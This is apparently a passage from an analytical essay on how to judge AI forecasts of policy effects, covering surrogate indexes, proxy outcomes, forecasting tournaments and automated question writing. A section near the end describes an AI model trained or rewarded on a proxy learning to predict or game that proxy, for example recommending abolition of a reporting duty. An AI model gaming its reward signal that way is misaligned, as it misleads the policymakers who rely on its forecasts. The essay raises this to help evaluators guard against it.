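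People also overestimate effects. Researchers post descriptions of unfinished studies on the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where more than 4,700 people have forecast the results. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed the first 100 projects, which drew 53,298 forecasts. Results were available for 66 of the projects. The forecasters overestimated effects on average, but the average forecast was still a good predictor of the actual effect. Academics were slightly more accurate than others, but expertise in the relevant field didn't help, and people who were more confident in their forecasts were less accurate. DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend shrinking the forecasts and giving more weight to people with good records.

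Ashokkumar and colleagues found that forecasts combining GPT-4's predictions with human ones were more accurate than either alone. This suggests that in 2026 people still noticed things GPT-4 missed. However, GPT-4 is several generations old, and nobody has repeated the comparison on Vivalt's questions.

Predicting who will respond is harder than predicting the average response. *The AI interviewer* cites a replication of 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 that recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. The effects of laws often depend on interactions. A tax credit that helps families on average may do nothing for those who don't file a return, and a forecast of the average wouldn't show that.

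### Five rule changes on Weibo

A platform that changes its rules for every user at once is more like a legislature than an experimenter is. For their 40 questions about changes to Weibo's fact-checking notes, Fan and colleagues gave four AI models the text of each rule change and up to 90 days of earlier activity. The models had to say whether measures such as the number of notes submitted would end up higher than, lower than or close to a projected no-change baseline. Twelve people familiar with the notes answered the same questions from the same material. The shares of correct answers were:

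| Forecaster | Days 1–14 | Days 29–90 | All 40 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 70% | 63% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 53% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 57% | 47% | 52% |
| Average of the 12 people | 51% | 49% | 50% |
| Qwen3.6 | 53% | 25% | 39% |
| Always answering "increase" | 40% | 40% | 40% |

GPT-6 Astra clearly beat the average person, but for Astra the exercise was a backtest, because the five rule changes date from November 2023 to October 2025 and its training data runs to April 2026. Fan and colleagues calculated the answers themselves, so Astra can't have memorised them, but its training data may include reports of how the changes turned out.

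The effective sample is also closer to five questions than 40, because the answers cluster by rule change. Of the 16 increases, 13 followed two of the rule changes, one that let more people write notes and one that paid them 5 to 50 yuan for an approved note. A forecaster could get several answers right by guessing that paying people for notes would produce more notes.

Another of the five changes was an update to the page describing the rules, and Fan and colleagues couldn't verify when any change in practice took effect. Five of the update's eight outcomes count as decreases. Activity was probably falling for other reasons that the baseline missed, since rewriting a help page seems unlikely to have driven contributors away. If so, a forecaster who correctly expected the update to have no effect would have lost points.

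The models could also predict the direction of an effect correctly without predicting its timing. In a separate task, Fan and colleagues used the models' judgments to set up a simulation of daily activity, adjusted it to fit the first 10 or 30 days after each change, and ran it forward. Its daily forecasts were almost unrelated to actual activity, with average correlations between −0.10 and 0.16. Some of the error may come from the simulation rather than the models.

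### From trials to statutes

Two papers in Vivalt's sample study policies a legislature might enact. The one on school phone bans came out too early to test GPT-6 Astra, so Astra's score includes only 14 questions about such a policy, all on limits on buying sugary drinks with food assistance. Most of the other papers test interventions such as AI tutoring, savings schemes or rewards for using less electricity at peak times, and none concerns a treaty.

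Forecasting a statute's effect also requires predicting how it will be enforced. Researchers running a trial make sure the treatment reaches the intended people, or at least record how many it reached, whereas a law's effect depends on inspectors, budgets, courts and whether people comply. Poor compliance made the forecast for American coke ovens wrong, and no amount of knowledge about the ovens would have revealed that problem in advance.

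Statutes also give people a reason to work around them. An experiment on property-tax appeals with a few thousand households is unlikely to make a tax office change how it values homes, but a law that encouraged every household to appeal might. *Second-Order Policy Effects as State Transitions* (Shu, 2026) lists several such responses, including gaming the rules, shifting burdens onto others and capture by organised interests. It also tests ways of predicting them on 96 real policies, but scores the predictions against Shu's own coding of the cases rather than what happened, so the results are weak evidence about forecasting skill.

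An effect can also change when a policy covers a whole economy. A review published by Anthropic combines 56 randomised American studies of job training and finds that offering someone a place raises their chance of employment by two to three percentage points. Suppose a government offers places to a million people and 25,000 more of them find work. If 10,000 of those jobs would otherwise have gone to people outside the programme, total employment rises by 15,000. An AI system that predicted the trial result perfectly would still overstate the national effect by two thirds if it applied that result to the whole country. The review also raises the question of whether such programmes would work during a large disruption of the labour market, which trials from calmer times can't settle.

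Vivalt's sample includes a three-month trial of AI in patent drafting and a two-year trial of an AI tutor, but treaties can take decades to have their full effect. Over that time, governments change, new technologies appear and legislators amend the original rules. The size of Astra's errors and the accuracy of its stated ranges on trials therefore may not carry over to such forecasts.

Optimism is still reasonable because many laws work partly through steps that resemble a trial. Forecasting the effect of a limit on sugary drinks, for example, requires knowing how shoppers respond when a product becomes harder to buy, and AI systems seem to be good at such questions. Forecasters could then add separate estimates of enforcement and evasion. Human forecasts are also weak, as the record of official cost forecasts shows. Vivalt argues that where no trial exists, an AI forecast only has to improve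 on the human judgment that a decision maker would otherwise use.

The models are getting better, too. On the same May questions, the error fell by 29% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, though most of that improvement came with the models in between, and the five newer models differ little. Developers can also train models on past experiments, as Kolluri, Wu and colleagues did in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, using 2.9 million individual responses from 210 experiments. Their best model's predictions for entirely new studies matched the real distribution of answers 36% better. No comparable collection of measured policy effects exists for training a model on statutes.

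Success at predicting trial results may not carry over to laws, because the tasks are so different. Hundreds of published trials resemble the next trial of a tutoring programme, and a model trained on them can estimate roughly how large such effects tend to be. Few laws have that many precedents. Methods that rely on simulated people have a further problem, which is that those people are too predictable. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports for the Pew Research Center that AI-generated survey respondents exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look nearly universal. A simulated public could therefore make a law look far more divisive, or far more popular, than it would be.

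Some tests presented as policy assessment measure something easier than predicting a policy's effects. In *Can Large Language Models Anticipate Behavioral Responses to Social Policies?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a model to predict which pension scheme, if any, a Chinese worker without a formal employer has joined. It scores 0.93 out of 1 on 2,350 workers it had not seen. But its inputs include whether the worker was enrolled before, which is a strong clue to whether the worker is enrolled now but little help in predicting how many people would join if the government lowered the minimum contribution. Scoring that prediction would require a province that changed its minimum contribution and an estimate of what enrolment would have been without the change.

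The study of sugary drinks shows how evaluators could collect such cases. The researchers registered their plan in April 2026, before they had results, and published the results the same year. If researchers did the same whenever a state passed a law that its neighbours lacked, both AI systems and people could forecast the effects from the plans. Such studies would be less reliable than randomised trials, but they would measure the effects of laws. The Social Science Prediction Platform has already hosted a project on age-verification laws for adult websites.

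Better comparison groups would make the measured effects more reliable. Vivalt cites a 2026 working paper in which Raj Chetty and colleagues use "digital twins" to predict how people in job-training programmes would have fared without the training. Social Finance, which works with the research group Opportunity Insights, describes a similar approach that matches trainees with comparable people in American census and tax records. It says the resulting estimates are as reliable as those from randomised trials and that researchers have checked the method against trial evidence. If the estimates are that reliable, evaluators could score forecasts about programmes that never had a control group. The approach would still need people who were not in the programme, so it could not help with a law that covers everyone.

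## Can an early proxy stand in for an outcome years away?

A proxy is an earlier, measurable quantity used in place of the outcome that matters, such as a job-training programme's effect on employment over eighteen months instead of nine years. Evaluators can use a proxy in two ways. They can estimate the long-run effect from early data and score the forecast against that estimate. Or they can ask the forecaster about the proxy itself, such as whether a regulator will issue ten fines by next December, and settle the question on that date. A question about a proxy gets a definite answer even if the proxy is unrelated to the late outcome, so evaluators can easily end up with a precise score that doesn't measure skill at forecasting that outcome.

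### Eighteen months of data for a nine-year effect

The leading method for estimating a late effect from early data is the surrogate index, developed by Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) in *The Surrogate Index*. ("Surrogate" is the medical term for a proxy.) It needs two datasets. The older one covers people whose early measures and late outcomes are both known. The newer one covers people in a study of the policy, whose late outcomes haven't happened yet. The method has three steps:

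1. In the older data, fit a model that predicts the late outcome from the early measures.
2. Use the model to predict the late outcome of each person in the new study.
3. Compare the average prediction for people who received the policy with the average for people who didn't. The difference is the estimated long-run effect.

Suppose a school district cuts class sizes and wants to know the effect on graduation ten years later. In older records, each extra point in maths is associated with a 0.4-percentage-point higher chance of graduating, and each extra point in reading with a 0.3-percentage-point higher chance. If smaller classes raise maths scores by 5 points and reading scores by 10, the estimated effect on graduation is 5 × 0.4 + 10 × 0.3 = 5 percentage points. The effects on the scores still have to come from a randomised trial or a method such as difference-in-differences.

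The key condition is that the policy affects the late outcome only through the measured proxies. For example, once we know a child's test scores and background, knowing their class size should not help us predict whether they graduate. If small classes also make children more persistent, and persistence helps them graduate without raising their scores, the condition fails and an estimate based on scores will be too low.

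It also fails if something unmeasured influences both the proxies and the outcome, a problem that *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) tries to solve. For example, attentive parents may raise both test scores and graduation rates. The older records would then make higher scores appear to improve a child's chance of graduating more than they do. Another condition, called comparability, is that the proxies predict the outcome in the same way in both datasets.

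*When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) points out that checking the key condition directly requires data on both the policy and the late outcome. Anyone with such data for the new policy wouldn't need the index.

Athey and colleagues therefore tested the method on a programme whose late results they already had. Greater Avenues to Independence (GAIN) was a Californian programme of the 1980s that helped people on welfare find work. In Riverside County, a randomised trial put 4,405 people in the programme and 1,040 in a control group. Over the next nine years, the programme raised average quarterly employment by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set the late Riverside results aside and built an index from 13,725 people in three other counties, ignoring which of them had been in the programme. The table compares the index with simply assuming that the early effect would last:

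| Early data used | Early effect, assumed to last (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 quarters | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 quarters | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 quarters | 10.8 | 6.5 |

With six quarters of data, the index came within 0.3 points of the true effect, while the early effect alone was almost double the true effect. Riverside had urged people to take any job they could find, and much of the early advantage faded. The index was also close for earnings, with an estimated gain of $239 a quarter compared with a true gain of $249.

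The test was slightly easier than it looks because the nine-year average includes the first six quarters, which account for about 2 of the 6.4 points. For the remaining thirty quarters, the index still implies an average effect of about 5.0 points, compared with a true average of 5.3.

With the full data, Athey and colleagues could check the conditions. Once six quarters of proxies were known, being in the programme added almost nothing to predictions of later employment, so the key condition roughly held. Comparability did not hold, because later employment in Riverside was about one percentage point lower than among people elsewhere with the same background and early record. The estimate still turned out well, but a policymaker in the 1980s couldn't have known that it would, or that six quarters would be enough when one quarter gave an estimate of 1.1. Most of the precision comes from the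 assumptions. If the programme could affect employment by routes other than the proxies, the six-quarter data are consistent with anything from a fall of 18.6 points to a rise of 12.4.

Athey and colleagues propose a public library that records which early measures have matched long-run results for each type of programme. Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023) provide some evidence of this kind in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, which applies the index to nine randomised trials in developing countries, including cash grants, deworming and psychotherapy, with outcomes measured 5 to 20 years later. The index underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average, whichever way they built it. They attribute this partly to missing proxies, and suggest treating the estimate as a reasonable lower bound.

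An error of 0.05 standard deviations is about as large as GPT-6 Astra's median error when it forecast the results of new economics experiments. A perfect forecaster scored against an answer key with errors that large would look roughly as inaccurate as Astra. The index's standard errors were also about half as large as those from the real long-run outcomes, which could make a biased key look trustworthy.

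The bias can also go the other way. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) considers cases where early investments lead to later ones. If people who did well early in the older data then received more training, the index counts the benefits of that training as effects of the early success, so it will overestimate the effect of a new programme that doesn't lead to the same follow-up training.

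### What internet companies have learned

People who run experiments for internet companies probably have the most practice at judging long-term effects from early results, since a large platform runs at least 10,000 experiments a year and most last a few weeks. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities. The participants agreed that effects seldom change sign over time. In 200 Netflix experiments, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. The participants also found it hard to improve on the simplest proxy, the early effect on the same measure.

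The platforms mostly check whether an early result would lead to the same decision as the later one. The early GAIN effect meets that standard because it had the right sign, even though it was too large by almost a factor of two. A scorer who wants to know whether a forecast of 6 points was better than a forecast of 12 also needs the size to be accurate.

Most workshop participants thought that an index works only for experiments of the same type as those it was learned from. An index learned from changes to notifications can be very misleading about changes to the ranking of posts. To learn an index from experiments alone, a company needs at least as many long-run experiments as the index has proxies. Many companies have too few, and legislatures have far fewer. American incident-reporting laws for AI are so few and so recent that nobody has data on how well early measures under such a law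 predict incidents five years later.

### When the proxy improves and the outcome gets worse

In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart-attack survivors with certain irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, and that the drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed those heartbeats. A large trial then took patients whose irregular heartbeats the drugs could suppress and randomly gave them either one of the drugs or a placebo. According to NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991), 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The drugs improved the proxy, irregular heartbeats, but more than doubled the death rate, from 3.5% to 8.3%.

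*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses this case to illustrate the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves a proxy, and better proxy values go with better outcomes, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. The drugs raised the death rate by 4.8 percentage points. If suppressing the irregular heartbeats had by itself saved one patient in 100, the drugs must have killed nearly six in 100 in some other way. Or the irregular heartbeats may have been only a sign of a damaged heart, so that suppressing them saved nobody. An evaluator who looked only at heartbeats could not have told either case from a drug that worked.

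*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* gives a more recent example of this problem, the diabetes drug rosiglitazone, which was approved because it lowered blood glucose. Outside medicine, Sigerson and colleagues describe an experiment in which Facebook turned off some of its quality controls, including its clickbait filter, for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. A forecaster who had predicted the decline would have been marked wrong at one month and right at two years.

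Reversals may be rare on average but still matter a great deal for policy. Sigerson and colleagues report that they are more common with changes to content quality and pricing, and with aggressive efforts to raise revenue. In each case, people can respond later in ways that undo the early gain. The same is true of many laws, because firms need time to find loopholes and voters need time to notice drawbacks.

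### Counting reports instead of incidents

The paradox can easily appear in a forecasting question, such as one about an incident-reporting law. As before, suppose that in the fifth year there would be 300 serious AI incidents without the law and 240 with it. Suppose also that developers voluntarily report 20% of incidents, and that the law raises this to 75%. The law would then reduce incidents by a fifth but triple the number of reports, from 60 to 180.

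A question such as "Will developers file more than 100 reports in the fifth year?" would be easy to settle, but the answer doesn't depend on whether the law works. A law that prevented no incidents would produce 225 reports if developers still reported 75% of incidents, and exactly 180 if they reported 60%. Any forecaster who understands that reporting is compulsory will answer correctly.

A surrogate index would do even worse. Places without the law have five incidents for every report, so a model fitted to their data would estimate 900 incidents from the 180 reports, almost four times the real number. Comparability fails because the law changes the relationship between reports and incidents.

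A better proxy would count incidents that come to light whether or not the developer reports them, such as deaths, lawsuits and service failures that customers notice. But deaths are too rare to show a change quickly, and lawsuits arrive late. Alternatively, the government could audit a random sample of developers every year, starting before the law takes effect, and count only what the auditors find. The audits are probably the best of these options, but somebody would have to pay for them before the legislature had voted.

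Once an evaluator has chosen a proxy, the resolution criteria have to name the source, the dates, the threshold and how the question resolves if the source disappears. The writer should look for cases that would satisfy the wording without the intended event, and for cases where the event happens but the wording excludes it. In the lawsuit example, "Will AI lawsuits fall?" would include copyright claims, while "Will courts find developers liable in fewer cases?" would leave out every case that settled. A question could instead cover claims for physical or financial harm filed in named courts in 2028, with a rule for counting several claims about the same incident.

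### Ratification, compliance and effect

Treaties offer tempting proxies because governments publish the dates on which they ratify them. But ratifying a treaty doesn't mean complying with it, and a country can comply without changing anything it would have done anyway. Take a treaty that limits each country's use of a harmful chemical to 50 units a year, and two invented countries:

| | Country A | Country B |
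|---|---|---|
| Ratified the treaty | Yes | Yes |
| Use without the treaty | 45 | 120 |
| Use with the treaty | 45 | 60 |
| Complied with the limit | Yes | No |
| Effect of the treaty | 0 | −60 |

A question about ratification gives the same result for both countries, while one about compliance counts Country A as a success and Country B as a failure, even though the treaty had an effect only in Country B. Countries may also be more willing to ratify a treaty whose limits they expect to meet anyway, in which case early ratification could be a sign that the treaty will have little effect.

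The three questions also test different abilities. Forecasting ratification requires knowing about parliaments and coalitions, while forecasting compliance requires knowing about the industry and how inspectors work. Forecasting the effect also requires knowing what the industry would have done without the treaty. An AI system with an excellent record on ratification might therefore be no use to a government that wants to know whether a treaty is worth signing. Compliance is better evidence of the treaty's effect if the evaluator first records a forecast of use without the treaty, because a limit far below that forecast is hard to meet by accident.

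### Choosing which early questions to ask

Forecasters have spent much more effort on answering questions accurately than on choosing them. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) at the Forecasting Research Institute tried to fix this. Between May 2022 and October 2023, they held interviews of about an hour with 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Each person gave a probability and then named earlier events that would change it substantially. The result is a conditional tree, a diagram that links each early event to the final outcome and shows how much the event would raise or lower the outcome's probability.

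The team turned the suggestions into 75 questions with full resolution criteria. One interviewee's worry became a question about whether, by 2030, AI systems would do any of several specific things, such as freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year. The team also adjusted thresholds to avoid questions whose answers were almost certain, since forecasters learn little from them.

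A question's value of information is how much a forecaster should expect its answer to change their belief about the final outcome. One of several ways to calculate it uses the chance component of the Brier score, p(1 − p).

Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that there will be fewer than 250 serious AI incidents in the fifth year. The chance component is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The early question is whether the regulator will fine a developer for failing to report an incident within 18 months. The forecaster gives this a 30% chance, and would raise the 40% to 68% after a fine and lower it to 28% otherwise. (These are consistent, because 0.3 × 68% + 0.7 × 28% = 40%.) Then:

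- after a fine, the chance component is 0.68 × 0.32 ≈ 0.218
- without a fine, it is 0.28 × 0.72 ≈ 0.202
- the average, weighted by how likely each answer is, is 0.3 × 0.218 + 0.7 × 0.202 ≈ 0.206

The answer is therefore expected to reduce the uncertainty from 0.24 to about 0.206, or by 14%. A more dramatic question is whether the legislature will abolish the regulator within 18 months. If abolition would lower the forecast from 40% to 5% but has only a 1% chance of happening, the same calculation gives a reduction of about 0.5%. Abolition would change the forecast more, but it almost certainly won't happen, and learning that it hasn't happened would change the forecast very little.

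McCaslin and colleagues asked eight superforecasters to rate 13 of the team's questions and ten popular AI questions from forecasting sites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the popular ones. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, the team's were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). But even the team's best question, about large-scale deaths caused by AI and an ineffective response, would reduce uncertainty about extinction by only about 6%, compared with about 0.3% for the best popular question.

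These results measure how much eight forecasters expect to change their minds, and they often spent less than a minute on a question. Nobody yet knows whether they will update as they said they would, let alone whether they should. McCaslin and colleagues propose checking the forecasters' actual updates when questions start to resolve in 2030.

McCaslin and colleagues did not require the early events to cause the final outcome, and an event can help predict an outcome without showing how a law affected it. The number of incidents in year two, for example, is probably an excellent guide to the number in year five whether or not the reporting law works. A proxy for the law's effect has to come out differently with the law than without it. An evaluator should therefore ask for forecasts of each candidate proxy with and without the law, and reject the proxy if the forecasts are the same or if,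 as with reports filed, they differ for reasons unrelated to the outcome.

### A workshop on AI policy

In 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, used early indicators to compare policies. They gathered about 20 forecasters and experts for two days. The organisers described four possible states of the world in 2030, which differed in how fast AI had advanced and how far companies and countries cooperated. Experts then identified developments that would push the world towards each state. The organisers matched the 20 or so most important developments with policies that might affect them, and teams made forecasts on the resulting questions.

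For policies on computer hardware, the proxy was the number of organisations at the forefront of AI in 2030. The group's median probability that there would be more than ten was 51% in one of the two cases they compared and 68% in the other, a gap of 17 percentage points. A policymaker who believes that a crowded race is dangerous could act on that gap, but on average only five or six people forecast each question, and the organisers warned against treating the forecasts as authoritative. Confounding may also explain part of the gap.

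The resolution criteria had problems too. An organisation counted as being at the forefront if it had carried out a training run using at least about a tenth of the computing power used to train the first transformative AI system. That threshold is undefined if nobody has built such a system by 2030. Another question defined a "moderate catastrophe" as a disaster that leads at least one senior official of a permanent member of the UN Security Council to publicly express concern. Like a count of reports, this measure could rise without any more disasters, because a policy that made governments pay more attention to AI would produce more statements of concern.

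Still, the exercise began with policies and looked for their measurable consequences, which most forecasting tournaments don't do. This turned disagreement about a policy into disagreement about particular numbers. An evaluator could repeat the exercise with AI systems on hundreds of policies, and most of the effort would then go into writing and resolving the questions.

### Letting AI write and settle the questions

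Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, built a system at FutureSearch that writes forecasting questions and later determines their answers. AI agents read 2,500 news articles and company forecasts, searched the web and drafted 14,073 questions. Other agents checked whether each question was unambiguous, worth asking and possible to settle automatically, which left 1,499 questions that would resolve by the end of 2025. In January 2026, three agents based on Gemini 3 Pro looked up each answer, and an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 examined the 131 questions on which they disagreed.

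A human expert then settled 100 of the questions by hand. The system had given the wrong answer to two and had failed to cancel two that had no valid answer. Bosse and colleagues estimate that the system's error rate is about 5%, with a plausible range of 2–10%, and that about 4% of the questions should have been cancelled, compared with about 8% on Metaculus, where people write the questions. Other experts who read a sample of the questions rejected 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed and called another 17% trivial or uninteresting. Each human check took 13 minutes on average, so settling the whole set by hand would have taken over 300 hours.

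When a small share of questions is resolved incorrectly, the scores of confident forecasters suffer most. A forecaster who gives 90% to events that happen should score 0.01 on each, but scores 0.81 when the resolver reverses the answer. If that happens on 2% of questions, the forecaster's average worsens by 0.016. The average of a forecaster who gives 60% worsens by 0.004. The Brier scores of Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 on the full set differed by 0.015. Resolution errors are therefore unlikely to make a bad forecaster look good, but they could change the order of two whose scores are close.

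The failures Bosse and colleagues describe would be common in policy work. One question asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five names connected with Venezuela to its sanctions lists. The Gemini agents answered incorrectly because they found no news of any such additions, and obscure official decisions often don't make the news. Another question asked whether the transport department would list certain grants on its website between two dates. Gemini accepted the current page because its "last updated" date fell in the right period, while Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes looked up archived copies. A government shutdown stopped one agency from collecting the data a question relied on. In two other cases, the named source had never published the required figure.

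Official announcements could also mislead forecasters. When a large institution announced that it intended to do something, it almost never did so within three months. A forecaster who has learned this will score well on many questions about regulations without understanding them.

The largest group, 337 questions, was about regulatory and policy actions. A typical example asks whether the EU will publish a rule requiring a minimum share of recycled plastic in new cars by 31 December 2025. The system can settle that question by checking whether the EU published the rule, but it can't settle whether the rule reduces plastic waste. Bosse and colleagues suggest extending the system to questions of the form "If policy X is enacted, will outcome Y occur?" This would bring the system closer to policy effects, though it would still be scoring conditional forecasts.

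Automation could also reduce the work of building conditional trees. On 500 of the questions, Bosse and colleagues had an agent write three to five smaller questions, forecast those first and pass the results to Gemini 3 Pro, whose Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. The research for the smaller questions took place two days later, which may explain a little of the gain. Still, AI systems can apparently write intermediate questions that help with the main one, a task for which McCaslin and colleagues needed 24 interviews.

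### Rewarding forecasters for the proxy

A proxy can stop working once people or AI systems have a reason to move it. Sigerson and colleagues give an example from internet platforms. Users who are active seven days after a change also tend to be active after sixty days, so a team might adopt seven-day activity as its target. If the team then sends everyone a notification every seven days, seven-day activity rises, but the reason it predicted sixty-day activity is gone.

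Training can teach an AI forecaster to predict the proxy instead of the outcome, even if no one is trying to cheat. Suppose a developer trains a model to forecast whether laws reduced serious incidents, and bases the answer key on the number of reports filed. If a reporting law increased reports while incidents fell, the answer key is wrong. A model that gives a 90% chance that the law reduced incidents receives a Brier score of 0.81, while one that gives 10% receives a better score of 0.01, so training would push the model towards the second answer. A proper scoring rule doesn't prevent this, because it rewards honest beliefs about whatever the answer key measures.

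The risk is greater if the same system also recommends policies. A model rewarded for finding policies that improve a proxy will tend to find the easiest ways to improve it, and these often make the proxy stop tracking the outcome. For example, if the target were fewer reports, abolishing the duty to report would score very well whether or not the outcome improved.

Using several proxies makes it harder for any one of them to mislead an evaluator. Athey and colleagues give the example of a clickbait advertisement that gets many clicks but few sales. An index based only on clicks would rate it highly. Adding the time visitors spend on the seller's website would lower the rating, because disappointed visitors leave quickly. An evaluator of the reporting law could similarly combine reports with lawsuits and audit findings. But the proxies need different weaknesses. Reports filed, reports per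 developer and pages per report would all rise when reporting became compulsory.

Evaluators can also keep some proxies hidden. For example, they could train or pay a forecaster based on ten early measures and test it on five others that it has never been scored on. If its error falls on the ten but not on the five, it has probably learned the quirks of the ten instead of how the policies work. Evaluators need to replace the hidden measures from time to time, because a developer who keeps choosing the model that scores best on them is gradually training on them too. Some scoring methods avoid proxies by comparing forecasters with one another, but they also have weaknesses.

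Hidden proxies have the same weakness as visible ones because both are measured early. If a law works for two years and then fails because firms have found a way around it, no measure taken in the first year is likely to show this. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment, and that even a few are valuable for checking whether a proxy works. The equivalent for policy forecasts is to record the five-year forecast along with the early ones, and to score it after five years. The AI system will probably be obsolete by then, but the evaluator will learn which early measures were reliable.

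## How do AI systems do in forecasting tournaments, and does that skill reach long-run policy questions?

In a forecasting tournament, many forecasters answer the same questions about the future and are ranked by score once the outcomes are known. The answers can't leak, because nobody knows them when the forecasts are submitted. Two tournaments, ForecastBench and FutureEval, supply most of the evidence that AI now forecasts about as well as the best humans. Nearly all of their scored questions are about events a few weeks or months away, so good results don't necessarily show that AI can predict a law's effects five years out.

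### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which releases a new set of questions every two weeks. The questions come from nine sources (Karger, Chen and colleagues, *ForecastBench*, 2024). Four are forecasting sites, including Metaculus and Polymarket, whose questions are called market questions. The other five are databases on subjects such as share prices and political violence. Software uses templates to turn their data into questions, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a given date. Forecasters answer each database question for eight dates, from one week to ten years ahead.

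The human benchmark dates from July 2024, when the institute recruited 39 superforecasters, people with some of the most accurate records in past tournaments. It gave each of them 20 questions over nine days. About halfway through, they could read one another's forecasts and discuss them. Each question received eight forecasts on average, and the median became the group's forecast. On questions up to 180 days ahead, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.096. The public's score, from a survey of 500 people, was 0.121, and the best AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122.

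AI systems released since then have answered later questions, which may have been easier or harder, so the scorers have to adjust for difficulty to compare them with the 2024 humans. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reconstructs their method for market questions from the published code. The scorers subtract the market's Brier score, based on its price on the day forecasts were due, from the forecaster's. If the price was 0.8 and the event happened, the market scored 0.04. A forecaster who said 0.9 scored 0.01, so the adjusted score is −0.03. A negative score means the forecaster beat the market.

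The leaderboard then converts the result to a Brier Index, which *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) defines as (1 − √Brier score) × 100. Always answering 50% gives an index of 50, and perfect foresight gives 100.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh the reasoning. The p-value for the difference between Cassi and the superforecasters was 0.41, which means that if both were equally accurate, a lead as large as the superforecasters' would occur by chance about two times in five. The p-values for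 the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

A high p-value doesn't show that two forecasters are equal, since a small or noisy sample will also produce one. The institute says that the intervals around many of the scores overlap widely and that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

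### FutureEval and the Metaculus Cup

Metaculus compares AI systems with people who answer the same questions in the same season. Its *FutureEval Spring Results* cover early 2026, when automated forecasters, or bots, answered 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus chose for their records on its site, answered 99 of them. The professionals had three days for each question, while the bots had only the last hour and a half and couldn't see the professionals' answers.

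Metaculus then forms two teams. The ten professionals make up one. The other consists of the ten bots with the best total scores on the questions that the professionals did not answer, so luck on the shared questions can't help a bot get picked. For a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast is its median. If the event happens, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / professional team's probability).

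If the professionals forecast 70%, the bots forecast 63%, and the event happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.63/0.70), or about −10.5. If the event doesn't happen, the formula uses the probabilities of "no".

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average score for each season in which professionals took part. The last column translates the average into a single question where the professionals said 70% and were right:

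| Season | Bot team's average score | Equivalent bot forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 62.5% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 64.0% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 58.6% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% |

The gap in summer 2026 was tiny, with a p-value of 0.935, but that p-value implies a standard error of about 3 points, so the true gap could be 6 points in either direction. The score is noisy because confident mistakes lose so many points. Suppose the professionals give an event a 10% chance, the bots give it 1%, and it happens. The bots lose 230 points on that question, which moves the average over 100 questions by 2.3. In spring, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the overall result was nearly a tie because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

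The top bots are much better than the typical bot. Wilson combined all 274 bots into one team, which scored −12.08 against the professionals, about as bad as the best bots of 2024. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in summer, compared with nine in spring. A government that buys an AI forecast therefore needs to know which system produced it, since only the best few have matched the experts.

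Anyone can enter the Metaculus Cup, and people and bots answer the same questions. The spring 2026 Cup had about fifty questions, and Astral Codex Ten reports that humans took the first two places and Preseen's AI system the third. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of Metaculus's analyses, reports that a much simpler bot, which Metaculus built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, came 33rd out of 1,130 entrants. It ranked slightly below the middle of the 54 entrants who answered at least three quarters of the questions.

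*Tetlock Among the Machines* (De Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August a bot was leading the summer Cup and AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with Preseen, but cautiously compares the Cups to exhibition matches. With fifty questions and hundreds of entrants, the winner is likely to be both skilled and lucky.

### Disputes over parity

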